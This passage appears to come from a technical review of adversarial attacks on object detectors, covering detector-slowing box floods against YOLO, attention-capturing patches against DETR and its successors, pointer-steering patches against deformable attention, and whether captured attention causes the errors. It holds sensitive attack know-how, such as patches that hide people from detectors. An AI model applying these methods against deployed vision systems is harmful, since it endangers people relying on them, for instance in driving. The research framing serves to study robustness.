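In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) used a flood of false boxes to slow the detector down. YOLO's network does the same amount of arithmetic for every image of a given size, but non-maximum suppression takes longer when more boxes pass the score threshold. If no two boxes overlap enough for one to be deleted, each pass removes only the box it has just examined, so n boxes require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 184 million for 19,200 boxes. By this count the growth is quadratic, although Shapira and colleagues call it factorial.

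Shapira and colleagues used a loss that raises the scores of boxes YOLO would otherwise reject and shrinks the boxes. The loss is also meant to preserve the detection of real objects, so that the attack is harder to notice. The attack increased total processing time by 45%, while YOLO still found 77% of the objects it had found before. In a video test, the frame rate fell from about 40 to 16 frames per second. When they dropped the part of the loss that preserves the detection of real objects, about 19,200 boxes passed the threshold and YOLO found only 18% of the original objects.

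These floods mainly used noise added to the whole image, although Wang and colleagues also demonstrated theirs with printed posters. Such noise can directly create boxes anywhere in the image, whereas a small patch would have to create distant boxes through the detector's receptive fields. The results show a weakness in non-maximum suppression, but not how much a small patch can slow a detector.

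Some newer detectors, including YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR (a fast relative of DETR), don't use non-maximum suppression. *TrackFlood* (2026) shows that an attacker can still fill their output with false objects. The delay then occurs in the tracker, the program that links detections from one video frame to the next. RT-DETR was the hardest to flood in sparse scenes because it has a fixed number of object queries, but it had the greatest overload in crowded ones.

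### Patches against newer YOLO versions

Patches still work in recent tests on later convolutional detectors, but few of these tests can be compared directly with the early results. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) describes universal patches that make YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 report the wrong traffic-light signal, such as a green arrow instead of a red one. YOLOv7 was slightly easier to fool, which the paper attributes to better data augmentation, optimisation and regularisation in YOLOv8. On two of the datasets, some real lights disappeared from the output and false ones appeared on the patch, so one patch can cause both kinds of error.

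*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) presents an attack that uses only the detector's scores to adjust the patch's position, pattern and size. The attack achieved "strict suppression" (the paper's term) in 77.5% of cases on YOLOv5, 89.7% on Faster R-CNN and 59.1% on YOLOS, a detector built on a vision transformer. Patch size can vary between cases, so these rates don't show that the transformer is more robust to a patch of a given size.

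*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) tests repeated rounds of attack and defence on YOLOv10. In each round, the researchers optimise a patch against the current detector and then train the detector to resist it. Patches from later rounds worked better on other detectors than earlier ones did, and adversarial training alone did not protect YOLOv10 effectively.

YOLOv10 combines convolutions with a self-attention module, and this result doesn't show whether the patches worked by drawing attention or by changing the convolutional features. YOLO11 and YOLOv12 also have attention layers, but no one seems to have published an experiment measuring how much attention a patch receives in either of them.

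## How do patches redirect attention in transformer-based detectors?

In DETR, a patch near one corner can make the detector miss objects all over the image, because every token in the encoder can attend to the token that the patch controls. In many newer detectors, each token attends to only a few locations, so there is no single token that all the others attend to. An attacker can instead change which locations the tokens attend to.

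### From the patch to a missed object

The largest patch that Lovisotto and colleagues used against DETR was 64×64 pixels, centred 80 pixels from the top and left edges of the image. Each cell of DETR's feature map corresponds to a 32×32-pixel square, so the patch covers one cell completely, half of each of the four cells beside it, and a quarter of each of the four diagonal ones.

In a vision transformer, an adversarial patch the size of one image tile initially changes only one token. In DETR, the image passes through convolutional layers before reaching the transformer, so the patch changes every token whose receptive field overlaps it. Lovisotto and colleagues targeted only one of these tokens, the one for the cell that the patch fully covers.

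Suppose a dog is on the far side of the image from the patch. In the first encoder layer, a token on the dog compares its query with every key and normally gathers information from the rest of the dog and the surrounding scene. If the patch's key produces a much higher logit than the others, the token receives mostly the patch's value instead. The layer adds this value to the existing token, which keeps some information about the dog, but the remaining five encoder layers start from a distorted version. Every other token that attended to the patch receives nearly the same addition.

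The decoder's object queries get image information only from the encoder's output. The query that would have detected the dog therefore attends to altered keys and values and may output "no object".

To cause this, the patch probably has to pass on misleading information as well as withhold context, since DETR still worked without any encoder layers. However, a model trained with an encoder depends on it more.

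### Attention-Fool on DETR

DETR has no class token, so Lovisotto and colleagues used the version of their loss that raises the patch's average logit over all queries. They applied it only to the first encoder layer, which they suspected is especially fragile because the convolutional backbone can feed it very large activations. They also targeted only the head with the highest loss at each step, a choice that had worked poorly on image classifiers. They say it works better on DETR, but give no figures for the alternatives.

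The ordinary part of the loss was cross-entropy with "background" as the target class, which pushes the detector towards missing objects. They optimised each patch for 1,000 steps, four times as many as on the classifiers, and tested it on 100 images from the COCO validation set. Each image was 800 pixels on its shorter side, so a 64×64 patch covered at most 0.64% of the image, and about 0.48% if the image had the common 4:3 shape.

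They attacked four versions of DETR. R50 and R101 have backbones with 50 and 101 layers. The DC5 versions have a feature map with twice the resolution in each direction, and so about four times as many tokens. The table gives mAP:

| Patch and loss | R50 | R50-DC5 | R101 | R101-DC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 53.0 | 54.3 | 54.4 | 56.7 |
| 64×64, ordinary loss | 34.9 | 17.7 | 31.8 | 34.7 |
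| 64×64, both losses | 21.0 | 7.3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 64×64, attention loss only | 29.5 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 10.2 |
| 56×56, ordinary loss | 37.7 | 24.1 | 32.1 | 38.3 |
| 56×56, both losses | 28.2 | 14.7 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| 56×56, attention loss only | 38.1 | 20.2 | 5.6 | 14.3 |
| 48×48, ordinary loss | 42.1 | 27.7 | 37.9 | 41.3 |
| 48×48, both losses | 34.9 | 18.9 | 9.8 | 17.1 |
| 48×48, attention loss only | 42.2 | 32.6 | 12.9 | 17.6 |

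Adding the attention loss strengthened the attack on every model and at every patch size. The gain was largest for the two R101 models, at 24 to 32 points, compared with 7 to 14 points for the R50 models. Lovisotto and colleagues observed that the larger models were more vulnerable to the attention loss but did not explain why.

The attention loss alone beat the ordinary loss in nine of the twelve comparisons, although it doesn't use the detector's predictions. On R101 with the largest patch, combining the two losses worked no better than using the attention loss alone. Lovisotto and colleagues concluded that for DETR, "fooling attention is all you need". That conclusion fits R101 much better than R50, where the attention loss alone was slightly weaker than the ordinary loss at the two smaller patch sizes. It was also weaker on R50-DC5 with the smallest patch, by about five points.

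More tokens did not protect the detector. With four times as many equally weighted keys, the patch's key needs a logit lead only about 1.4 higher to receive the same share of attention, and the patch also fills more cells at the higher resolution. R50-DC5 had a lower mAP than R50 in every row with a patch, while R101-DC5 had a slightly higher mAP than R101.

Shrinking the patch weakened the attack less abruptly than it did on vision transformers. Even the 48×48 patch covers the whole targeted cell, whereas a patch smaller than a vision transformer's tile lets the attacker control only part of the token's input.

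The reason for the large gain is not entirely clear. Lovisotto and colleagues had argued that ordinary attacks neglect attention weights because the gradient through them is weak. However, the effect through the weights was typically about a fifth as large as the effect through the values in the first encoder layer of R50-DC5, compared with about a fourteenth in the first layer of ViT-B. By this measure, an ordinary attack should neglect attention less in DETR than in ViT-B, yet the attention loss often helped the attacker more against DETR. Lovisotto and colleagues also published no comparison of DETR attacks with and without momentum, although momentum had mattered a great deal on the classifiers.

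### What the mAP figures count

Lovisotto and colleagues ignored every predicted box with more than half of its area under the patch, to exclude false boxes on the patch and objects hidden beneath it. They applied the same rule to the boxes of real objects and to the images without a patch.

A false 64×64 box directly on the largest patch therefore doesn't count, but a false 200×200 box containing the whole patch does, because the patch fills only about 10% of it. Large false boxes could have contributed to the lower scores, but missed objects are the more likely cause because the attack aimed for "background". On R101, the detector must have missed most objects that the patch did not touch.

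Later papers sometimes list these results next to others that used a different test. Jayasundara and colleagues' table of attacks on DETR-R50 lists an mAP of 21.0 under Attention-Fool and a clean score of 42.1. They took the 21.0 from an earlier paper on attacking detection transformers. It matches Lovisotto and colleagues' figure for R50 with the 64×64 patch, but the clean score in that test was 53.0.

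The clean scores differ because the test images differ. DETR-R50 usually scores about 42 mAP on all 5,000 validation images, but it scored 53.0 on Lovisotto and colleagues' 100 images after filtering. An mAP computed on so few images depends heavily on which objects appear in them. Attention-Fool lowered the score by 32 points, or 60%, from the correct baseline of 53.0. Using 42.1 as the baseline would make the drop look like only 21 points, or 50%.

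Two other differences make the comparison unfair. Most attacks in the later table change every pixel of the image slightly, whereas Attention-Fool changes less than 1% of the pixels, with no limit on how much each one changes. The table also lists 10 to 150 steps for Attention-Fool instead of the 1,000 that Lovisotto and colleagues report for DETR. Ranking these attacks would require running them all on the same images.

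### Attracting only the tokens on the object

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors*, argue that a patch should not be optimised to attract every query, because object features differ from background features and also vary between object classes. A patch that attracts one group of queries well may therefore attract another poorly. In their attention maps, a patch optimised to attract queries from the whole image mainly changed the attention of nearby tokens.

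A patch optimised to attract all of DETR's tokens may not work on many newer detectors, because they restrict the encoder's attention in different ways, often to locations around objects. However, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) reports that a different kind of attack, which makes faint changes to the whole image, transferred well between variants of DETR.

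Lovisotto and colleagues showed that one patch in a corner can attract attention from tokens across the whole image, at least in DETR. But they made a new patch for each image and had full access to the model. Wang and colleagues wanted one patch that hides many different people from detectors it was not optimised on, and the differences between features matter more in that setting.

Their attack, LQA, puts the patch on the object itself. While optimising it, they place it at a random position inside a person's box. One term of the loss then rewards attention between the patch's tokens and the other tokens in that box. Written out, it is

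L_enc = −Σ_j Σ_i a(patch token j, object token i)

where a is the attention score and the attacker minimises the loss. In the paper's notation, the first token supplies the query and the second supplies the key. Taken literally, the formula rewards the patch for attending to the object, but the stated aim is to make the object attend to the patch. The order may be a misprint, since Wang and colleagues describe the term as redirecting the model towards the patch.

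The attack also targets the decoder, which Attention-Fool does not target. After each cross-attention step, the decoder adds the information gathered from the encoder to the object query used to gather it. The patch can affect the gathered information, but the initial object queries are learned during training and are the same for every image. Wang and colleagues found that the result increasingly resembled the incoming object query in later decoder layers, which suggests that the patch's influence fades.

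To counter this, the attack computes how much each encoder token and the incoming object query contribute to the result, and scales the contributions to sum to 1. It then minimises the logarithm of the object queries' total share. Suppose the object query contributes 6 units, the patch's token 1 and the other encoder tokens 3, so the patch's share is 10%. If the attack reduces the object query's contribution to 2, the patch's share rises to 17%, but the other encoder tokens' share also rises, from 30% to 50%. This loss term therefore increases the influence of the encoder's output as a whole, and the rest of the attack has to corrupt that output.

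Wang and colleagues considered directly raising the patch's share of attention. They rejected this because each object query tends to handle objects in a particular part of the image, which makes it hard to match the patch's tokens to the right queries.

### Results of the localised attack

Wang and colleagues optimised every patch on DETR and tested it on five other detectors. Anchor-DETR, DAB-DETR and Conditional-DETR change how the object queries represent positions or how attention uses them. Deformable DETR and DINO use the sparse attention described below. This DINO is a descendant of DETR and is unrelated to the image encoders DINO and DINOv2. During testing, they placed the patch at the centre of each person and made its side 0.13 times the height of the person's box, or about 39 pixels for a person 300 pixels tall.

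The table shows the drop in average precision for people on the Inria test set, at an overlap threshold of 0.5. The "background only" patch just raises the background scores. GNS, the second-best method on average, rescales gradients to improve transfer.

| Detector | Score without patch | Background only | Patch-Fool | GNS | LQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor-DETR | 80.9 | −32.7 | −33.8 | −34.4 | −64.4 |
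| DAB-DETR | 79.8 | −26.4 | −33.9 | −37.5 | −60.4 |
| Conditional-DETR | 75.0 | −38.3 | −56.3 | −57.3 | −68.5 |
| Deformable DETR | 81.2 | −36.5 | −42.5 | −45.2 | −56.6 |
| DINO | 85.0 | −16.7 | −12.5 | −22.1 | −38.5 |
| Average | | −30.1 | −35.8 | −39.3 | −57.7 |

LQA was the strongest attack on every detector. Patch-Fool, which is designed to attract all tokens, beat the background-only patch on four of the detectors but did worse on DINO. The two detectors with sparse attention lost the least under LQA. But DINO also had a Swin transformer backbone, while the others had a ResNet50, so its smaller loss may have little to do with sparse attention.

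On 1,695 COCO images containing people, LQA again caused the largest drop on every detector. The size of its lead is uncertain because the published table contains an error. The table gives the average of LQA's five drops as 33.8 points, but they average 39.2. Wang and colleagues base their claimed lead of about 5 points over GNS on the lower figure, while the individual results imply a lead of about 10 points.

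A test of whether the attack was localised compared how much attention the patch gained from object tokens and from background tokens. The gain from object tokens was 4.8 times the gain from background tokens for LQA, and 1.3 times for Patch-Fool.

On the Inria images, the background-only patch lowered the score by 30.1 points on average. Adding the decoder term increased the drop to 34.4 points, adding the encoder term instead increased it to 52.0, and adding both increased it to 57.7. Most of the increase therefore came from the encoder term. On DAB-DETR, adding only the encoder term was slightly more effective than adding both.

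The balance between the losses mattered nearly as much. During the search, LQA gives more weight to a loss that has recently stopped falling. With fixed, equal weights, the average drop was only 38.4 points, slightly less than GNS achieved. Similarly, in Patch-Fool's experiments on image classifiers, an attention loss weakened the attack until Fu and colleagues dealt with its conflicts with the cross-entropy loss.

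Wang and colleagues did not run the most informative comparison, which would have been with a version of LQA that attracts all tokens but keeps the same weighting, placement and other losses. Patch-Fool differs from LQA in several of these ways, so its lower score doesn't show that localisation made the difference. Wang and colleagues also did not test Attention-Fool, or use a plain patch of the same size to measure how much of the drop came from covering part of the person. Covering affects all the methods alike, so it shouldn't change their ranking.

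### Deformable attention

Ordinary attention requires a lot of computation because it compares every token with every other token. With 2,500 tokens, each head computes 6.25 million attention weights. In Deformable DETR, each query attends to only a few locations. With four locations per query, each head computes only 10,000 weights. Lovisotto and colleagues suggested that mechanisms of this kind are probably less exposed to their attack, but did not test them.

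The output of deformable attention for query q is

output(q) = Σ_h W_h Σ_k A_hqk · W′_h x(p_q + Δp_hqk)

Here h indexes the heads and k indexes the few locations that each head samples. The reference point p_q is the query's own position in the feature map, and adding the offset Δp_hqk to it gives the location to sample. x(…) is the feature at that location, and W′_h turns it into a value. A_hqk is the attention weight, and each head's weights sum to 1 over the locations it samples. W_h combines the heads.

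The model predicts the offsets and weights from the query token's own features. It doesn't compute a dot product between the query and a key, so the attacker has no key to move towards the queries.

In deformable attention, different queries read different locations, so an attacker has no single token that every query reads. For example, a query at column 30, row 20 with offsets (−1, 0), (2, 1), (0, 3) and (1, −2) reads four nearby locations. It gives a patch at column 2, row 2 a weight of exactly zero, whatever the patch's pixels are. In ordinary attention, the patch's key would always have some weight, which the attacker could raise.

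The attacker can still try to change the offsets. To make the query in this example sample the patch, one offset has to become (−28, −18). The offset depends on the query token's features, so the patch must first influence those features. It can do this through the convolutional backbone if the patch lies within the token's receptive field, or in a later layer if the token has sampled a location that the patch had already changed. Nearby tokens should therefore be easier to redirect than distant ones.

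### Steering the pointers

Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, developed attacks on these offsets, which they call pointers. A conference version of the paper followed in 2025. Their attacker has full access to the model and uses a loss that measures how far each pointer lands from a chosen target T:

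L_in = Σ (p_q + Δp_hqk − T)²

The sum runs over queries, heads, locations and layers, and omits averaging constants. Minimising it draws all pointers towards the target T. A second term raises the scores used to compute the attention weights. This term may have little effect, because raising all of a query's scores by the same amount leaves its weights unchanged after the softmax. Also, if every pointer already leads to the target, the target receives all the attention whatever the weights are.

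Alam and colleagues built four attacks from these losses:

- The inward attack draws pointers towards a target location. It needs neither the correct labels nor the detector's own loss.
- The outward attack drives pointers away from a location, with the same limited information.
- The standalone attack draws pointers to the patch itself and also optimises the patch to increase the detector's loss.
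- The collaborative attack divides these tasks between two patches. A source patch steers the pointers to a target patch, and the target patch's pixels increase the detector's loss.

The collaborative attack splits the two jobs between separate patches, which can be in different places. Alam and colleagues imagine a person wearing the source patch on a T-shirt while the target patch is on a nearby bag or tent, but they report only digital tests.

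The patches were optimised for Deformable DETR on 360 COCO images and tested on 40 others, all at 768×768 pixels. The total patch area ranged from 12×12 to 48×48 pixels, at most 0.4% of the image. The standalone and collaborative attacks reduced average precision to 0%, even with the smaller patches. The inward and outward attacks needed larger patches because they were not optimised to cause detection errors.

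Up to four source patches or four target patches made the attacks stronger, and spreading the patches evenly over the image worked better than placing them at random. Both results fit the idea that a patch mainly redirects the tokens around it. Adding attention layers to the detector made it harder to attack. Alam and colleagues made a single source pattern that worked at several locations, and it performed about as well as a separate pattern for each location.

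None of the attacks compared in these tests uses the detector's loss alone, so we can't tell how much steering the pointers adds to an ordinary patch. The benefit of extra source patches suggests that it adds something, although each extra patch also gives the attacker more pixels. The published formulas contain no step that keeps pixel values within the range an image can store. If the patches went outside that range, as DPatch's could, the attacks would be less dangerous in practice than in the tests.

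### Patches across several cameras

Alam and colleagues also attacked MVDeTr, which locates pedestrians using several cameras. It projects the features from every camera onto a shared map of the ground, and a deformable transformer combines them. Its pointers can lead from one camera's view to another's, so a patch visible to one camera may affect the detections the system makes from the other cameras' views.

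The experiments used the Wildtrack dataset, which has seven cameras with 1280×720 images. Each attacked view contained either one 46×46 standalone patch or a pair of 32×32 patches with almost the same total area. Detection accuracy fell to 0% when the patches covered only 0.1% of the seven images combined, which means attacking about three cameras. The paired attack still worked when the source patches were in some views and the target patches were in others.

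The accuracy measure here, MODA, subtracts both missed people and false detections from the number of real people, then divides by that number. A system can therefore score 0% even if it finds some of the people. If there are ten people, finding five and reporting five false ones gives 0%. Alam and colleagues' example images contain both kinds of error.

### Do older attention attacks carry over?

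Alam and colleagues conclude that attacks on ordinary attention don't work on deformable attention. Their evidence is a baseline attack that barely reduced Deformable DETR's average precision, even with larger patches. The baseline draws mostly on Attention-Fool and partly on Patch-Fool, so it doesn't test either one directly. Alam and colleagues also don't say how they adapted a loss on keys to a model that computes no keys, or whether they included the ordinary detection loss.

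The conclusion is plausible for a patch that relies on one shared key, because the formula for deformable attention has no such key. It doesn't extend to every patch made with an older method. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Patch-Fool patches optimised on DETR lowered Deformable DETR's score by 42.5 points, but the background-only patch, which doesn't target attention, already lowered it by 36.5 points. All these patches sat directly on people, and an attacker who can put the patch on the object has less need to capture attention from a distance.

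Sparse attention therefore seems to remove one weakness, the single token that can attract all queries at once. Alam and colleagues' results suggest that the pointers are a new weakness, but the evidence is limited to 40 test images for one detector and one dataset for another.

### Newer detectors

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM Era*, tested patches on several recent detectors, including RT-DETRv2, a newer version of the fast detector RT-DETR. They also tested Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, open-vocabulary detectors that look for whatever object the user names. Grounding DINO is built on a transformer, while YOLO-World belongs to the convolutional YOLO family.

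For each model, Liang and colleagues optimised a universal patch with full access to the weights. They placed it digitally at the centre of a person and made each side half as long as the shorter side of the person's box. In a box of 100×250 pixels, the patch is 50×50 pixels and covers 10% of the area, more than twice the share that LQA's patch would cover.

To control for the effect of covering part of the person, the researchers also tested a plain grey square. The failure rate is the share of images in which the detector fails with the optimised patch, counting only images in which it still finds the person with the grey square. The researchers divided failures into three kinds: no box at all, a box on the patch, and a box that matches neither the person nor the patch. The last kind includes badly fitting boxes that contain part of the person. The tests used 331 everyday photographs similar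 to those used for optimising the patches, and 999 street scenes from the Waymo driving dataset.

| Detector and images | Failure rate | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETRv2, photographs | 61.9% | 53.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| RT-DETRv2, street scenes | 80.4% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 18.7% |
| Grounding DINO Tiny, photographs | 63.6% | 49.4% | 3.4% | 10.8% |
| Grounding DINO Tiny, street scenes | 62.1% | 8.8% | 16.6% | 36.7% |
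| Grounding DINO Base, photographs | 54.9% | 29.9% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| Grounding DINO Base, street scenes | 40.2% | 1.4% | 18.0% | 20.9% |
| YOLO-World, photographs | 18.2% | 15.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| YOLO-World, street scenes | 25.3% | 22.4% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

The transformer-based detectors were vulnerable, but not clearly more so than convolutional ones. On the photographs, the failure rate was 78.3% for YOLO11s and 65.3% for YOLO26s, both higher than for any of the transformer-based detectors. YOLO-World was much more robust than either, so the differences among the YOLO models were larger than those between convolutional and transformer-based detectors.

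In street scenes, Grounding DINO usually reported a box in the wrong place instead of reporting nothing. This error may be harder for a larger system to detect than a missing box. The confidence threshold may explain part of the difference between detectors. Liang and colleagues kept boxes scoring at least 0.3 for the open-vocabulary detectors and at least 0.5 for the others, and a lower threshold lets more poor boxes through. But YOLO-World also had the 0.3 threshold and rarely misplaced a box.

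Liang and colleagues did not measure attention, so the boxes on the patch do not establish that it captured the model's attention. They optimized patches to lower the highest match between any region and the word "person" in Grounding DINO, and the highest "person" score in RT-DETRv2. A patch could do either by changing the features of the person it covers, without drawing attention from distant tokens.

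No published experiment seems to optimise a patch directly on DINO, RT-DETR or Grounding DINO with a loss on attention or pointers. Co-DETR, another successor to DETR, seems to have no published patch tests of any kind.

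## Does the captured attention cause the errors?

In DETR, patches optimised to draw attention do nearly all their damage through the one token they target. It is less clear whether the harm comes from the attention this token receives or the content it passes on. The evidence for image classifiers is even weaker, because published attacks on them always combine an attention loss with an ordinary one.

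### Three explanations

Captured attention and errors could be related in three ways:

- **Capture:** the model fails because attention moves to the patch, and would have answered correctly if its attention weights had stayed normal.
- **Content:** attention does move to the patch, but the values that the patch passes on would have caused the error anyway.
- **Disruption:** any large change in the attention weights causes errors, and concentrating them on a patch is only one such change.

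Suppose the patch raises its token's attention weight from α₀ to α and changes its value from v to v′, while the weighted average of the other values stays at u. The attention output then changes by

(α − α₀)(v − u) + α₀(v′ − v) + (α − α₀)(v′ − v)

The first term is the effect of changing only the weight, the second is the effect of changing only the value, and the third appears only when both change. In the example below, the weight rises from 0.01 to 0.9 and u is 10. A misleading patch changes its value from 10 to 50, while an empty patch has a value of 0 throughout.

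| Weight | Value | Output, misleading patch | Output, empty patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 10 | 9.9 |
| Patched | Clean | 10 | 1 |
| Clean | Patched | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Patched | Patched | 46 | 1 |

The empty patch causes errors through the attention weight alone, by depriving the query of other information. The misleading patch needs both changes. Neither has much effect without the other, so the error can't be meaningfully divided between them.

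### Restoring one token in DETR

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Lovisotto and colleagues. They ran DETR's convolutional backbone on each image with and without the patch. In the patched image's feature map, they replaced the one cell that their attention loss targets with the same cell from the clean image, then ran the transformer on the result. The table gives mAP for the 64×64 patches on the same 100 images as their main tests.

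| Model | No patch | Both losses | Both losses, cell restored | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, cell restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50 | 53.0 | 21.0 | 51.9 | 34.9 | 39.0 |
| R50-DC5 | 54.3 | 7.3 | 52.9 | 17.7 | 17.5 |
| R101 | 54.4 | 2.1 | 48.9 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| R101-DC5 | 56.7 | 4.2 | 56.6 | 34.7 | 35.7 |

For patches made with both losses, restoring one cell recovered 89% to almost 100% of the lost mAP. R101 had the largest remaining deficit, about 5.6 points. With a 56×56 patch, that deficit shrank to 0.9 points.

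The result is most striking for the DC5 models. Each cell of their feature map corresponds to a 16×16-pixel square, so a 64×64 patch completely covers 16 cells. Restoring one of these cells removed nearly all the damage, even though the other 15 still carried features computed from the patch.

The model barely recovered from patches made with the ordinary loss, so these patches must work differently. They could still involve attention, because the experiment restored only the cell that the attention loss targets. An ordinary patch might draw attention through a neighbouring cell or spread its effect over several.

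Lovisotto and colleagues describe the experiment as replacing a "key", but they also use "key" to mean a whole cell of the feature map. DETR computes both the key and the value from that cell, so replacing it should restore both. The experiment therefore shows that the targeted token is responsible, but doesn't separate the effect of its attention weight from the effect of its content.

Patch content did little harm in the 15 remaining cells, which the attack had not optimised to attract attention. This suggests that the attention weight matters. However, the restored cell may have carried more harmful values than its neighbours. Restoring only its key, and then only its value, would settle this for the first encoder layer.

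### Attacks that optimise only attention

Lovisotto and colleagues optimized some patches using the attention loss alone, and the largest of these reduced R101's mAP to 2.1. Restoring the targeted cell raised it to 50.7. The optimization never used the detector's predictions, so it could not select content for its ability to cause errors. Drawing attention was therefore enough to produce a harmful patch in this model.

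A patch optimized only to capture attention may still carry harmful content as a side effect. Keys and values are both linear projections of the same features, so an attack that makes a cell's features larger tends to lengthen both its key and its value. Lovisotto and colleagues suspected that large activations from the backbone make DETR's first encoder layer fragile. If so, the patch may combine a high attention weight with an abnormally large value.

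No comparable result exists for image classifiers, because both Attention-Fool and Fu and colleagues' Patch-Fool add the attention loss to cross-entropy. The classifiers kept much of their accuracy in the tests without conflict handling or normalisation, where the attention loss probably dominated the search. This would be evidence against captured attention causing the errors if the patches had drawn a lot of attention, but they may not have.

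### Errors without an attention loss

An attacker doesn't need to target attention to defeat a small vision transformer. A cross-entropy attack with momentum reduced ViT-T's robust accuracy to 0.0%, so an attention loss could not lower it further. This fits the content explanation, but a patch optimised only to cause errors may still cause them by drawing attention.

*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) introduces an attack that treats the attention weights as constants when computing the gradient, so the search follows only the effects that pass through the values. The resulting images transferred well to other models, which shows that an attacker can do without the gradient through attention. This result does not show that attention stayed normal, because the weights could still change when the models processed those images. The attack also used faint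 changes rather than a patch.

Gu and colleagues looked for signs of capture in patches made with cross-entropy alone. They computed the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel and measured what share of its total magnitude fell inside the attacked tile, which covers 0.51% of the image. They also counted how often the pixel with the largest gradient lay inside that tile.

| Model | Share of gradient in tile, correct class | Largest gradient in tile, correct class | Share of gradient in tile, wrong class | Largest gradient in tile, wrong class |
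|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.42% | 0.17% | 0.55% | 0.25% |
| DeiT-S | 1.98% | 8.3% | 2.21% | 9.63% |
| ResNet18 | 0.24% | 0.01% | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| DeiT-T | 1.04% | 3.67% | 1.33% | 6.49% |

In DeiT-S, the attacked tile had about four times the gradient expected for its area, whereas in ResNet50 it had slightly less than expected. Gu and colleagues concluded that adversarial patches mislead DeiT by attracting attention. Yet 98% of the gradient for the correct class was outside the tile, and they acknowledged that the model's main attention stayed on the object.

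These figures also measure saliency, not attention weights. Saliency can fall when capture is nearly complete, because the softmax responds weakly to further changes once a weight is close to 1. The table has no figures for the same tiles before the attack, so the difference between models is easier to interpret than the change within one model.

Their mathematical account of the attack goes beyond what they measured. It assumes that the patch's attention weight is close to 1, then computes how far a token moves from its clean state by changing only the attention weights, not the vectors they multiply. This leaves out the change in the patch's own vector, so the calculation assumes that captured attention causes the errors instead of testing whether it does.

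Gu and colleagues also cite the lower fooling rate of MLP-Mixer, which has no attention. But a patch still fooled it nearly a third of the time.

Later work often takes it as established that captured attention causes the errors. Chattopadhyay and colleagues, for example, say that a patch causes misclassification by increasing the attention to its token, which then steers the class token. In *DRIFT*, attention averaged over all layers and heads moved to the patch while a robot failed to pick up a bowl, but this does not show that the robot would have succeeded if attention had not moved.

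Maps from a single layer are even less conclusive. Lovisotto and colleagues found patches that fooled DeiT-B even though attention in the last layer changed only slightly. These patches may have captured attention in an earlier layer or worked mainly through their content.

### Disrupting attention without a patch

Jayasundara and colleagues argue that transformer-based detectors fail whenever their attention loses its structure, whether or not it concentrates in one place. Their attack changes each pixel by at most 8/255 and adds no patch.

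The attack first runs the detector on the clean image and selects the tokens inside every box that scores above 0.5. It then records those tokens' attention logits in the last encoder layer and computes a corrupted version of them. Over ten steps, it changes the pixels to bring the actual logits closer to the corrupted ones, without using the detector's loss. The researchers tried four corruptions:

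- **Dispersion** sets all logits to zero, so every token receives the same attention.
- **Re-ranking** reverses their order, so the least attended token becomes the most attended.
- **Permutation** shuffles them among the tokens.
- **Peak-suppression** gives the highest logit to the least attended token and the lowest logit to all the others.

The table shows the effect of each corruption on an example with four keys, whose logits are 4, 2, 1 and 0. It also gives the mAP that Jayasundara and colleagues measured for DETR-R50 and for DINO, a detector with deformable attention, here with a Swin-L backbone.

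| Corruption | Target logits | Target weights | DETR-R50 | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 0.83, 0.11, 0.04, 0.02 | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Random noise in the image | none | none | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| Dispersion | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Re-ranking | 0, 2, 3, 4 | 0.01, 0.09, 0.24, 0.66 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Permutation | 1, 4, 0, 2 | 0.04, 0.83, 0.02, 0.11 | 2.58 | 9.22 |
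| Peak-suppression | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.95 | 2.48 | 1.59 |

All four attacks reduced DETR-R50's mAP to below 3, while random noise of the same strength lowered it by only about two points. Dispersion, which removes all concentration, did slightly more damage to DETR than peak-suppression, which aims to put nearly all the attention on one token. Concentration therefore doesn't seem necessary for an attack on attention to succeed.

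This experiment doesn't isolate the attention weights either. To change the logits, the attack has to change the image features, and the values depend on those features too. A diagram in the paper shows the value vectors unchanged, but it depicts what the attack aims for, not what happens in the detector during the attack. The researchers also don't report how closely the final attention weights matched each target, so four different targets may have damaged the features in similar ways.

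DINO shows most clearly why the captured attention may not be what causes the errors. Its deformable attention computes weights from the query token's own features, so the attack can change those weights only by changing the tokens on the object. The decoder could then fail because those tokens no longer describe the object well, even if the altered weights did no further harm.

Random noise is too weak a control to exclude this possibility. A better control would be noise of the same strength, optimised to corrupt the features while keeping the attention weights close to normal. The nearest available comparison is AFOG, an attack introduced in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025). AFOG's "attention map" is a set of learned weights that determine how strongly the attack changes each pixel. The attack doesn't target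 the model's self-attention, and its loss covers only the predicted boxes and classes.

With the same limit on pixel changes and the same ten steps, AFOG reduced DETR-R50's mAP to 4.1. Targeting attention lowered it to 0.97, so most of the damage was possible without targeting attention. Jayasundara and colleagues note that the encoder's attention also collapses under AFOG, and that it remains partly intact when AFOG fails. Both observations are consistent with the collapse causing the detector's errors, but also with damaged features causing both the collapse and the errors.

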